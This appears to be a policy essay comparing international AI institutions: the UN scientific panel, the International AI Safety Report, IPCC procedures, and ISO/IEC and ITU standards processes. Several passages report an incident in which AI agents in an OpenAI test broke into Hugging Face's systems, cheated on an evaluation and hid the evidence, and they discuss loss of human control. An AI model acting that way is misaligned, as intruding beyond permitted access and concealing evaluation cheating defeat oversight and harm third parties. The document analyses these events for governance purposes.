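# New international AI institutions for expert consensus and safety standards, and whether to place them in the UN, in the OECD or on their own

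## What the proposed bodies would do, and which bodies already exist

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the rest of the world uses them. The United States alone holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN report summarised in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Many governments cannot test these models themselves. Since at least 2018, when France and Canada suggested an intergovernmental panel on AI, politicians and researchers have proposed international bodies to make up for this.

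Most of the current debate concerns two jobs. A scientific panel, a group of experts with a mandate from governments, would report what is known, disputed and unknown about AI's capabilities and risks. A standards body would write safety standards, which are agreed requirements or test methods for making, testing or running an AI system safely. Pressure for a new institution grew in September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) The 22 leaders who signed it asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global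 oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

### Two jobs with different needs

A typical question for a scientific panel is whether AI models can escape human control. The UN has had such a panel since August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. UN News (2026) reported that the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools, will obey instructions. Agents in a test at OpenAI then broke into another company's systems, and the panel examined that case in its first thematic brief. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for losing control, which had now occurred together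 in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put no probability or date on a severe loss of control. It offered decision-makers options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but did not recommend any. In its summary of the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel also gave a reason for doing this work internationally, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

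A standard would specify how developers must test a model before release, and one that covers part of this is in draft. Singapore has proposed a standard for testing generative AI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The draft, which ISO lists as TS 42119-8, covers how to assess systems that respond to text prompts with generated text, including how to interpret and document the results. Its methods include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Singapore's agencies expect common methods to make results reproducible and comparable, according to *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026).

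ISO's summary of the draft describes a method but gives no deadline. Any requirement to use the method before release has to come from elsewhere, such as a law, a contract or a company's own promise. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* similarly says that standards can define how to control an AI agent and what evidence it must leave, while governments decide who has to comply, who inspects and what the consequences of failure are.

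The two jobs require nearly opposite things of governments. A panel needs independence from them. A state whose companies lead in AI has a motive to understate a danger, and a state that has fallen behind may want to exaggerate it, so readers will discount any finding that an interested government could have edited. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* for a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers who act for their states. The UN panel has one, at least on paper. UN staff support its work without directing it, and no UN organ reviews or approves its findings.

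The panel's independence from companies is harder to establish. Its September brief drew on disclosures by the two companies involved, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research. In July the panel found that existing safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

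A safety standard, by contrast, needs governments' consent, because it has no effect if no state adopts it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a US body that would test frontier models up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the US market, wherever the developer came from. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* pointed out that he did not explain how such a body would compel Chinese developers to take part. Exclusion from the American market would hurt a Chinese company, but it could still release the same model everywhere else.

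Countries can be put under some pressure to consent, though. Ho and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, whose standards many non-members follow out of self-interest. They also cite aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without the international certification. For AI, they suggest rewarding countries that join with access to models or computing power, and placing import restrictions on those that stay out.

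### The range of proposals

Two surveys from 2023 provide categories for these ideas. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and grouped them by function into seven models. The table lists each model with a familiar precedent and a doubt that Maas and Villalobos report or raise.

| Model | What a body of this kind does | Precedent | Doubt |
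|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know, without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The science of AI risk is young, and researchers lack access to data |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on a response, often in non-binding form | G7, G20, OECD | Broad membership can mean slow and weak agreement |
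| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitors, licenses or prohibits | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States may never agree to such intense oversight |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Gives early warning and coordinates the response to incidents | Financial Stability Board | Help may arrive too late once a dangerous system is in use |
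| International joint research | Pools money and talent in a shared project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | It may draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Brings the technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | It may spread technology that others can misuse |

Stating what experts agree on is scientific consensus-building. Setting safety standards can fit several models. If the standards are voluntary, it is norm-setting; if states write them into national law, it is coordination; and if outsiders check compliance, it is enforcement. People who call for "a standards body" may therefore mean anything from a body that publishes voluntary test methods to an inspectorate. The September call includes standards, verification and meetings at capability thresholds, so it covers norm-setting,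 enforcement and emergency response.

Technical standards are also easier to agree on. Maas and Villalobos cite research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The April 2026 meeting that considered Singapore's draft fits this pattern. Experts from more than 35 national standards bodies attended, including American and Chinese experts, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

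Ho and colleagues first listed the functions that might be needed internationally, then grouped them into four hypothetical bodies. Several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such bodies would oversee. Another co-author, Bengio, is now co-chair of the UN panel.

The proposed Commission on Frontier AI would convene experts to assess questions such as which AI capabilities are suited to use in weapons, how AI could aid development and how regulation affects innovation. It would have little research to draw on, whereas the IPCC assessment its proposers use for comparison drew on 14,000 scientific papers. They would therefore also have the Commission hold workshops and publish research agendas to get the missing research started. They doubt that a Commission with broad political representation could reach consensus effectively, and suggest that less formal panels might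 respond faster.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help states implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, though states would find more intrusive monitoring harder to agree on. Because speed is again a concern, the proposal suggests that a small group of states with frontier developers or relevant expertise may have to address urgent risks first.

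The other two proposed bodies are a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project. The Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would buy or build advanced AI and bring it to societies that the market serves badly. It could also offer access to its systems as a reward to states that accept safety rules. The Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to companies' models so that they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Neither body would directly build expert consensus or set safety standards.

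Ho and colleagues allow for mergers and think the Commission and the Safety Project are an obvious pair. Neither of the pairings they describe includes the Governance Organization. A good reason to keep it separate from the Commission is that a body that needs governments to sign a standard has a motive to soften findings that would offend them. But the standards depend on the science, since states that disagree about the risks have little reason to accept common rules. The Commission and the Governance Organization therefore need a working link even if they are separate institutions.

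### Who does what today

Existing organisations already cover a good part of this ground:

- The UN's scientific panel writes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments.
- The International AI Safety Report reviews the science on advanced AI and its risks. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated the 96 experts for its first edition, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*.
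- The OECD issues AI principles and keeps a database of policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, in which *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the entry on the UN panel.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, writes technical standards. Its security group had 25 work items on AI agents in late 2026, up from eight a year earlier, as Biometric Update reported.
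- ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, write voluntary standards for AI through a joint committee.
- AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, compare methods through a ten-member network. It completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).
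- The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, is a separate intergovernmental body for cooperation on developing and governing AI.

Two groups of experts already report on the state of the science, so anyone who wants another panel has to show what it would add. Standards work lacks authority across borders more than it lacks drafters. Several bodies write test methods or best practice, but ISO, IEC and the ITU cannot make developers use them. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to impose requirements on developers. Binding duties come from individual jurisdictions, including California and the EU.

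### How the UN and the OECD decide

The United Nations has 193 member states, almost every country, including the United States and China. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions and a simple majority for the rest, although the Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote. An Assembly resolution can set up a body, as it did with the scientific panel, but it cannot oblige states to regulate their AI companies. The Security Council can bind all members on matters of peace and security if nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States vetoes the decision. The UN system also includes specialised agencies such as the ITU, each with its own treaty, members and voting rules.

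The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a much smaller, Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy market democracies, which had 38 members after Costa Rica joined in 2021. The United States is a member, but China and India are not. Under the OECD's founding convention, members decide by mutual agreement, so a single objection can block a text. If a member abstains instead, the text goes ahead but does not apply to that member. OECD Decisions are legally binding on the members that adopt them, but Recommendations, including the AI principles, are not.

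The UN's rules work for a scientific panel, because a majority of the General Assembly can create one and it needs no state's permission to publish. They are less helpful for a standard, because a majority can outvote the United States and China, which build most frontier models, but cannot bind either of them. Of the two, only the United States is a member of the OECD. According to Maas and Villalobos, small clubs often move faster because their members already think alike, but critics warn that a regime without China could end up fractured and ineffective.

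### Four places to put the work

In their surveys, Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing organisations should take on the roles, and Maas and Villalobos list possible hosts without comparing them in detail. Governments have four main options for where to place a new body.

Governments can place a new body in the UN, either by a General Assembly resolution or as a specialised agency with its own treaty. They can place it in the OECD, where it would start with an existing legal home, staff and budget. They can found a standalone organisation and choose its members and voting rules, though they would have to negotiate all of them. Or they can divide the work among several linked bodies. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, leaned towards such a division in September 2026 when he proposed a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions and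 leaves detailed duties to later agreements. He pointed to the ITU for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification.

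## How a scientific panel reaches consensus

A scientific panel combines the views of many experts into one text, and someone has to decide the final wording. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments decide the final wording of the summary. The writers decide the final wording of the International AI Safety Report, and the 40 members of the UN's AI panel decide theirs. Who decides affects how strong a warning is, how soon it comes out and how easily governments can disown it later.

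### The IPCC: governments approve every line

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments begin each assessment by agreeing on an outline. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau that the governments elect picks the authors from the nominees. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the report. For many findings, they use a fixed scale of probability, on which "likely" means at least 66 per cent.

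Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors have to respond to every comment. Reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 volume about physical science. Because the chapters of an assessment run to thousands of pages, the authors also write a short summary for policymakers.

The governments then meet to approve that summary line by line. A sentence passes only when no government still objects to it. Lead authors attend and check each change against the chapters, so delegates can soften or delete a finding but cannot add one that contradicts the science. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

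The main benefit of this procedure is that a government that has approved every sentence can hardly claim afterwards that the findings are somebody else's opinion. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the drawbacks in June 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

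Governments can also remove content when they approve a summary. In 2014, they took figures that sorted emissions by countries' income group out of the summary on cutting emissions, though the figures stayed in the underlying report. They may have been so contentious because they bore on who was responsible. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the UN panel's finding that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If both countries had to approve that sentence, they could argue over it at length.

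### The International AI Safety Report: the writers decide

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It covers a narrower subject than the UN panel does: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers and governments can manage them. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues published the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

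Governments take part through an advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. These nominees and other outside reviewers comment on drafts, but the writers keep full discretion over the content. Because there is no final plenary or vote, the writers can issue short updates between editions, and they published two in late 2025.

This freedom gives the report less political weight. A government that nominated an adviser has not approved anything, so if it dislikes a finding, it can say that its nominee only commented on a draft. But the writers can publish a finding that a government would have blocked, and they can report disagreements among experts without first settling them.

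### The UN panel: independence from governments, with few written rules

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted at a summit in 2024. General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the panel on 26 August 2025. The panel must inform policy without prescribing it. The resolution limits it to non-military uses of AI, so the panel also leaves out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain.

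The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General drew up after an open call. They serve for three years and come from 37 countries, with no more than two members from any country. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and the resolution rules out UN employees. As UN "experts on mission", the members have promised not to seek or accept instructions about their work from any government or other source.

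Panel members who promise not to take instructions can still have a conflict of interest because of who pays their salary. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies. Critics have accused some of those companies of suppressing unwelcome research by their employees. Almost every government in the negotiations wanted to protect the panel from the industry. But industry also employs many of the people who know how the most advanced models work, so a complete ban on its employees would have deprived the panel of some expertise.

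The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) worked fast. In its preliminary report, it reported holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online between its first session in March and publication on 1 July. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch briefing, co-chair Maria Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half. In describing its process, the panel mentions no outside review before publication. It describes wider consultation with external experts as a later step that will build on the preliminary report.

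No government approved the text. The panel says that it had full discretion over the content, that the report represents a broad consensus, and that individual members may disagree on particular points. It does not say how many members must agree before it includes a finding, and it does not list dissents, so readers cannot tell whether all 40 members support a finding or ten of them doubt it.

Part of the reason is that Resolution 79/325 sets out no procedure for adopting the AI panel's rules. At the IPCC, the member governments adopt the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. According to Oweke, governments settled for a vague text out of political expediency because they could not agree on detailed principles. The bloc of developing countries had wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose channel for governments to give administrative guidance.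 Richer countries firmly opposed any channel that might carry political influence, and the developing countries did not get one.

Governments were also wary of the UN. Several UN agencies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for shrinking donations, so member states wanted the UN to supply logistics and stay out of the findings. The resulting arrangement is mixed. UN University staff help with drafting and answer to the panel on content, but the rapporteurs came from bodies such as the ITU and UNESCO, which have their own AI programmes. The work depended on donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The panel's chapter on governance also describes a UN-based platform as a "promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists, and presents it as a complement to other venues. Readers who already distrust the UN will notice that this favourable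 view comes from a UN panel.

Thematic briefs let the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI respond to events. The panel published its first, on loss of human control, on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It labelled the brief an "advance unedited version" and posts later versions at the same address. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny to publish sooner seems reasonable for an event that policymakers were already discussing, provided that the panel corrects the brief when better evidence comes in.

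| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments agree on the outline of each assessment | Follows from the 2023 AI summit; covers general-purpose AI and its risks | Resolution 79/325; covers opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain |
| Choice of experts | Governments and observers nominate; an elected bureau selects | The chair leads the writers; 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people; the General Assembly appoints them for three years |
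| Drafting | Volunteer authors assess published research | A writing team with more than 100 contributors | The members, with help from UN staff |
| Review | Experts, then experts and governments | Advisers and other outside reviewers | No outside round reported for the first report; consultation follows publication |
| Approval | Governments, line by line for the summary | The writers | The members, by broad consensus |
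| Release | A full assessment every six to seven years | A full edition about once a year, with updates in between | An annual report, with briefs as needed |

### How consensus weakened a warning about sea level

People often worry that consensus favours whatever the most cautious participant will accept. The IPCC's 2007 treatment of ice sheets is the best-known case, and governments were not the main cause of its caution.

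In its Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range covered water expanding as it warms, melting glaciers and some loss from the ice sheets. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had already shown some glaciers there speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this, and the authors had not agreed on a method for projecting it.

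They did disclose the gap. The summary warned that larger values were possible and that too little was known to give a best estimate or an upper bound. As an illustration, the authors calculated that the top of the ranges would go up by another 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in step with temperature. But the headline number was 59, and the corresponding figure in the 2001 assessment had been 88. Someone who compared only the two numbers would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, although the observations pointed the other way. (The periods and methods differ somewhat, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.)

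O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed IPCC authors and studied IPCC documents for *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*. They found that the IPCC gave no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet in part because new observations had unsettled the earlier view of it. How the IPCC chose people for the writing groups and how those groups worked together also played a part. All of this happened among scientists before government delegates began debating the summary, so removing governments from the process would not have added the missing ice to the sea-level projection.

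In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, himself an IPCC author, and three colleagues had argued that policymakers also need to know about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out or play down. The IPCC later moved in that direction. Its 2021 assessment gave a likely range for sea-level rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions, then added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out because the behaviour of ice sheets is so uncertain. The authors could include the higher figure without agreeing on how probable it was.

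### Two AI reports on loss of control

Ressa's account of the UN panel sounds a lot like the ice-sheet problem. She said the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, The National reported. At the launch she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript. She explained that 40 scientists from different backgrounds work towards a middle position. The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, the UN report should be milder than the Safety Report, whose writers do not need such a consensus.

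Both documents discuss loss of control, which allows a rough test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. The first edition, from 2025, reported that some experts consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes that passage.

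The July wording of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was, if anything, more alarming. The panel stated in its executive summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating. Further on, it wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems receive more agency and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. It neither added that today's systems are too weak to escape control nor described the range of expert opinion on the question.

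The text that needed a consensus of 40 people is not the softer one, so the simple version of the worry does not hold here. This is a weak test, though, because five months passed between the two reports, and in that time AI models became considerably better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The two groups also answered slightly different questions. The Safety Report assessed whether systems could get beyond human control now, while the UN panel assessed whether anyone has a reliable way to prevent it.

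I suspect that the second kind of statement is simply easier to agree on.

An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in three can both sign a sentence saying that there is no guarantee against it. The sentence sounds serious and is probably true, but it fits almost any level of risk, so it gives a finance ministry little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. Consensus seems to have removed from the UN report the information about how likely experts think a catastrophe is, much as the 2007 summary lacked an upper bound.

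The panel could have included that information, since its mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, and its report lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The examples on that list include productivity, jobs and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not loss of control. The sourcing is also thin in places. The governance chapter cites *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, to support the statement that reliable methods of retaining control remain underdeveloped. A paper that old can explain why the problem is hard, but it cannot show that the problem was still unsolved in 2026.

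Both co-chairs went further than the agreed text when they spoke for themselves. In the press release that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued with the report, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", and Ressa spoke of risks to "our species". The report's executive summary mentions catastrophic outcomes, but the examples directly after it are of people misusing AI for fraud, cyberattacks or biotechnology. This difference gives some idea of what the negotiation left out.

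By September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a real incident to work with. Its press release defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This is a lower bar than the Safety Report's, because people who can't reliably stop a system may still manage to stop it on a given day. A government that compares the two documents without knowing this may mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in findings.

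The brief also makes a more specific argument on the subject than the July report does. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel wrote that ordinary errors often decline as a system becomes more competent. But if a system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, greater competence can make things worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal. The OpenAI agents, which set out to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, were an example. The panel did not treat the lack of a probability estimate as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

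### Competing remedies

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. It proposed splitting the work between the UN and a separate body of independent scientists. The UN would run a broad process with deep involvement from member states, in cycles of several years, as the IPCC does. The independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year.

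They also warned against combining the two, because a scientist-led process under the UN's name might dilute the content on risks and still fail to gain the legitimacy that the UN can offer. A year later the General Assembly set up a panel very close to this. The warning about dilution looks wrong so far, since the panel's language on loss of control is strong, though it lacks numbers. The question of legitimacy is still open. States appointed the members but did not approve the findings, and nobody knows yet whether governments will treat those findings as their own when a decision requires them to give something up.

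Oweke writes in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, but complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. The UN panel is more isolated from governments than the IPCC is. Governments could reduce that isolation somewhat by commenting on the panel's questions and drafts, while its members keep the final decision. Government nominees already have a similar role in the Safety Report, which has not taken years to publish.

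Bengio defended the stricter separation at the July briefing, after a journalist asked whether the panel was repeating the mistake of the early IPCC, which described the problem for decades without getting enough action. He answered that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth, and he cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that people who had seen such wrangling advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. His argument is persuasive on accuracy, but it does less to answer the journalist's point that governments can accept a scientific finding and still not act on it. The UN's design gives the Global Dialogue the task of getting governments to act on findings.

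A more radical proposal is for NeurIPS, one of the largest academic conferences on machine learning, to take the lead instead of governments. Rishi Bommasani argued in *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025) that the field has ways of producing evidence and is beginning to develop ways of summarising it, but has no mechanism for forming a consensus. He wants the conference to start with pilots that borrow lessons from the IPCC. He rejects the objections that AI researchers disagree too much and that a conference should stay out of policy.

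NeurIPS looks more useful as a source of evidence for the existing panels than as a replacement for them. It can reach thousands of researchers, already organises peer review on a large scale, and could survey the field to find out how opinion on a question is distributed. The UN report lacks this information on loss of control. But technology companies employ many of the researchers who publish at NeurIPS, so conflicts of interest would be a bigger problem there than on the UN panel. Machine-learning researchers are also not the obvious people to assess effects on jobs, children or elections. No government has asked NeurIPS for its findings, so governments could easily ignore them.

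### Whether both AI reports are needed

Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. This helps with coordination, but it also means that when the two reports agree, they are less independent than they seem. The UN panel's report cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly, including where its security chapter introduces loss of control as a risk of misaligned AI. Critics who distrust Bengio's well-known views on AI risk have a reason to discount both. The same small group of experts also has to find time to write, advise on and review two reports a year.

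There are still good reasons to keep both reports for now. The UN report covers agriculture, education, languages and human rights, which matter a great deal to countries that use AI but do not build it, and its authors come from many of those countries. The Safety Report covers a narrower subject in much more technical depth. It also assesses how AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons, a topic the UN panel can only partly address under its mandate. Merging the reports would probably either shorten the technical work or crowd out the subjects that gave developing countries a reason to support the UN panel.

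The case for two reports would be stronger if they divided the work openly. The Safety Report could assess advanced models in detail, including the spread of expert opinion on severe risks. The UN panel could then judge that assessment and explain what it means for countries in different situations, without redoing the research. The two reports would need common definitions, starting with loss of control. Preferably, they would also have different chairs, so that the UN panel's agreement with the Safety Report counts as a second opinion. The next opportunity to divide the work this way is the panel's first comprehensive report, which is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

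## How a safety standard is written and given force

A scientific panel has done its job once it publishes, but a safety standard has no effect until developers follow it. Approval by ISO, IEC or the ITU is fairly routine compared with getting developers to comply, though these bodies' voting rules affect what a standard can contain.

### ISO and IEC: no country has a veto

Some of the national standards bodies that belong to ISO and IEC are government agencies, and others are private associations. ISO/IEC (2026) set out a common procedure in their joint directives. In each technical committee, a national body can be a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or an observer, which can comment. Companies have no vote, but their engineers often take part as experts nominated by a national body.

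A national body can propose a new standard. So can the committee's secretariat, another committee, certain partner organisations, the board that supervises technical work and the chief executive. The proposer has to justify the project, name someone to lead it and supply at least an outline of a draft. The participating members then vote by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve it and at least four of the members in favour nominate experts to do the work, or at least five if the committee has more than 16 participating members. A vote against counts only if the member gives a reason.

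The requirement for experts could be a problem for standards on frontier models, because few countries have people who have tested one. If only a handful of members have the necessary knowledge, though, the directives allow the committee to ask the supervising board to let the project start with fewer experts.

The nominated experts write the draft by consensus in a working group. National bodies then have eight to 16 weeks to comment, which is their main opportunity to change the technical content. According to ISO, the resulting draft standard passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Every full member can vote at this stage, including those that took no part in the writing. A final yes-or-no vote then runs for two months.

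A draft defeated under these rules can still pass later. In September 2007, national bodies rejected a draft standard for a document format that Microsoft had developed. They then met to deal with the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that the draft passed with 75 per cent of participating members in favour and 14 per cent of all votes against. Critics accused Microsoft of encouraging its business partners to join national committees and vote yes. AI developers would have similar reasons to care who sits on those committees.

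Singapore's draft on testing generative AI is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC class as an intermediate document rather than a full international standard. A proposal for a technical specification still has to pass the same opening vote as a proposal for a full standard.

### The ITU: one government can block a sensitive text

The ITU is an organisation of governments, with 194 member states according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*. Companies can join its standards arm and submit drafts to its study groups, the committees that write the standards. Under ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), a purely technical text can take a faster route without formally consulting governments, while texts with policy or regulatory implications normally take a slower route.

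On the slower route, the study group first decides that a draft is mature, a step called determination. Governments receive at least three months' notice of the meeting at which the group wants to approve the draft, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree to let it do so. At the meeting, the draft goes back to the study group if any member state's delegation opposes it. A delegation with doubts can instead abstain, put a reservation on record or ask for four more weeks to think.

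A safety standard for frontier models would almost certainly have regulatory implications, so any government present at the ITU, including the United States or China, could block it alone. At ISO and IEC, the American and Chinese standards bodies each have one vote among many. A demanding safety standard would therefore be harder to pass at the ITU, but governments would find it harder to disown one that passed there, because none of those present had objected.

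The ITU's security committee, Study Group 17, is now taking standards for AI agents through this procedure. Its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) shows that the number of work items on the subject rose from eight to 25 at a single meeting in Geneva on 1–10 June 2026. The new items include a common data model for the identity of agents, security rules for agents that call on other agents or tools, and a report on weaknesses in the OpenClaw agent framework. One planned report, closer to the concerns of the UN's scientific panel, would propose controls for misaligned behaviour in AI agents, using evidence from the system cards in which frontier developers describe their tests of a new model.

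A work item is only a decision to start writing a standard, and getting one accepted isn't difficult. According to ITU (2026), the group accepted 71 of the 78 new items that members proposed across all security topics. The June meeting approved no standard on agents, though it determined a more basic text on security requirements for AI systems, which could come up for approval at the next full plenary, in January 2027.

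Ten of the 11 drafts considered for approval on the slower route also passed. The exception was a guide to digital watermarking. Governments evidently rarely block security standards, but the ten texts covered subjects such as 5G networks, cloud computing and software supply chains, where governments had less to disagree about than they would over limits for frontier models.

The June meeting also created a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, which the ITU launched on 9 July. When an agent logs in or makes a payment, the system at the other end has to establish whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do. The focus group is open to outsiders and cannot approve standards. Under its ITU terms of reference, it is to harmonise definitions and find gaps for future standards to fill. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*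 also lists security benchmarks and methods for continuously assessing agents among the planned results. The chair comes from the French company Thales, and the ITU's summary of the June meeting names a vice-chair from Huawei.

Developing countries are well represented in this work. Biometric Update counted 42 national delegations at the June meeting, 29 of them from countries that borrow from the World Bank. The standards would make agents easier to trace and suspend. They would be less useful against agents that break into a system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because a break-in bypasses the login where identity would be checked. A government also could not use them to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

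### How a voluntary text gains force

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes a division of labour in which industry standards supply technical detail, domestic regulation builds on those standards, and international bodies handle issues that cross borders. Microsoft has an interest in this arrangement because it gives companies a large part in writing the detail. The EU regulates products, including AI, in roughly this way.

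The EU's AI Act sets out requirements in general terms, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to turn these into detailed, testable specifications. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. A company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough, so most companies prefer the standard. European organisations can adopt an ISO or IEC text as their own, so a voluntary international standard can gain legal effect in 27 countries.

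Trade law is a weaker source of pressure to follow a standard. Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Peru invoked this rule after the EU reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifying word, and the WTO's judges sided with Peru in 2002.

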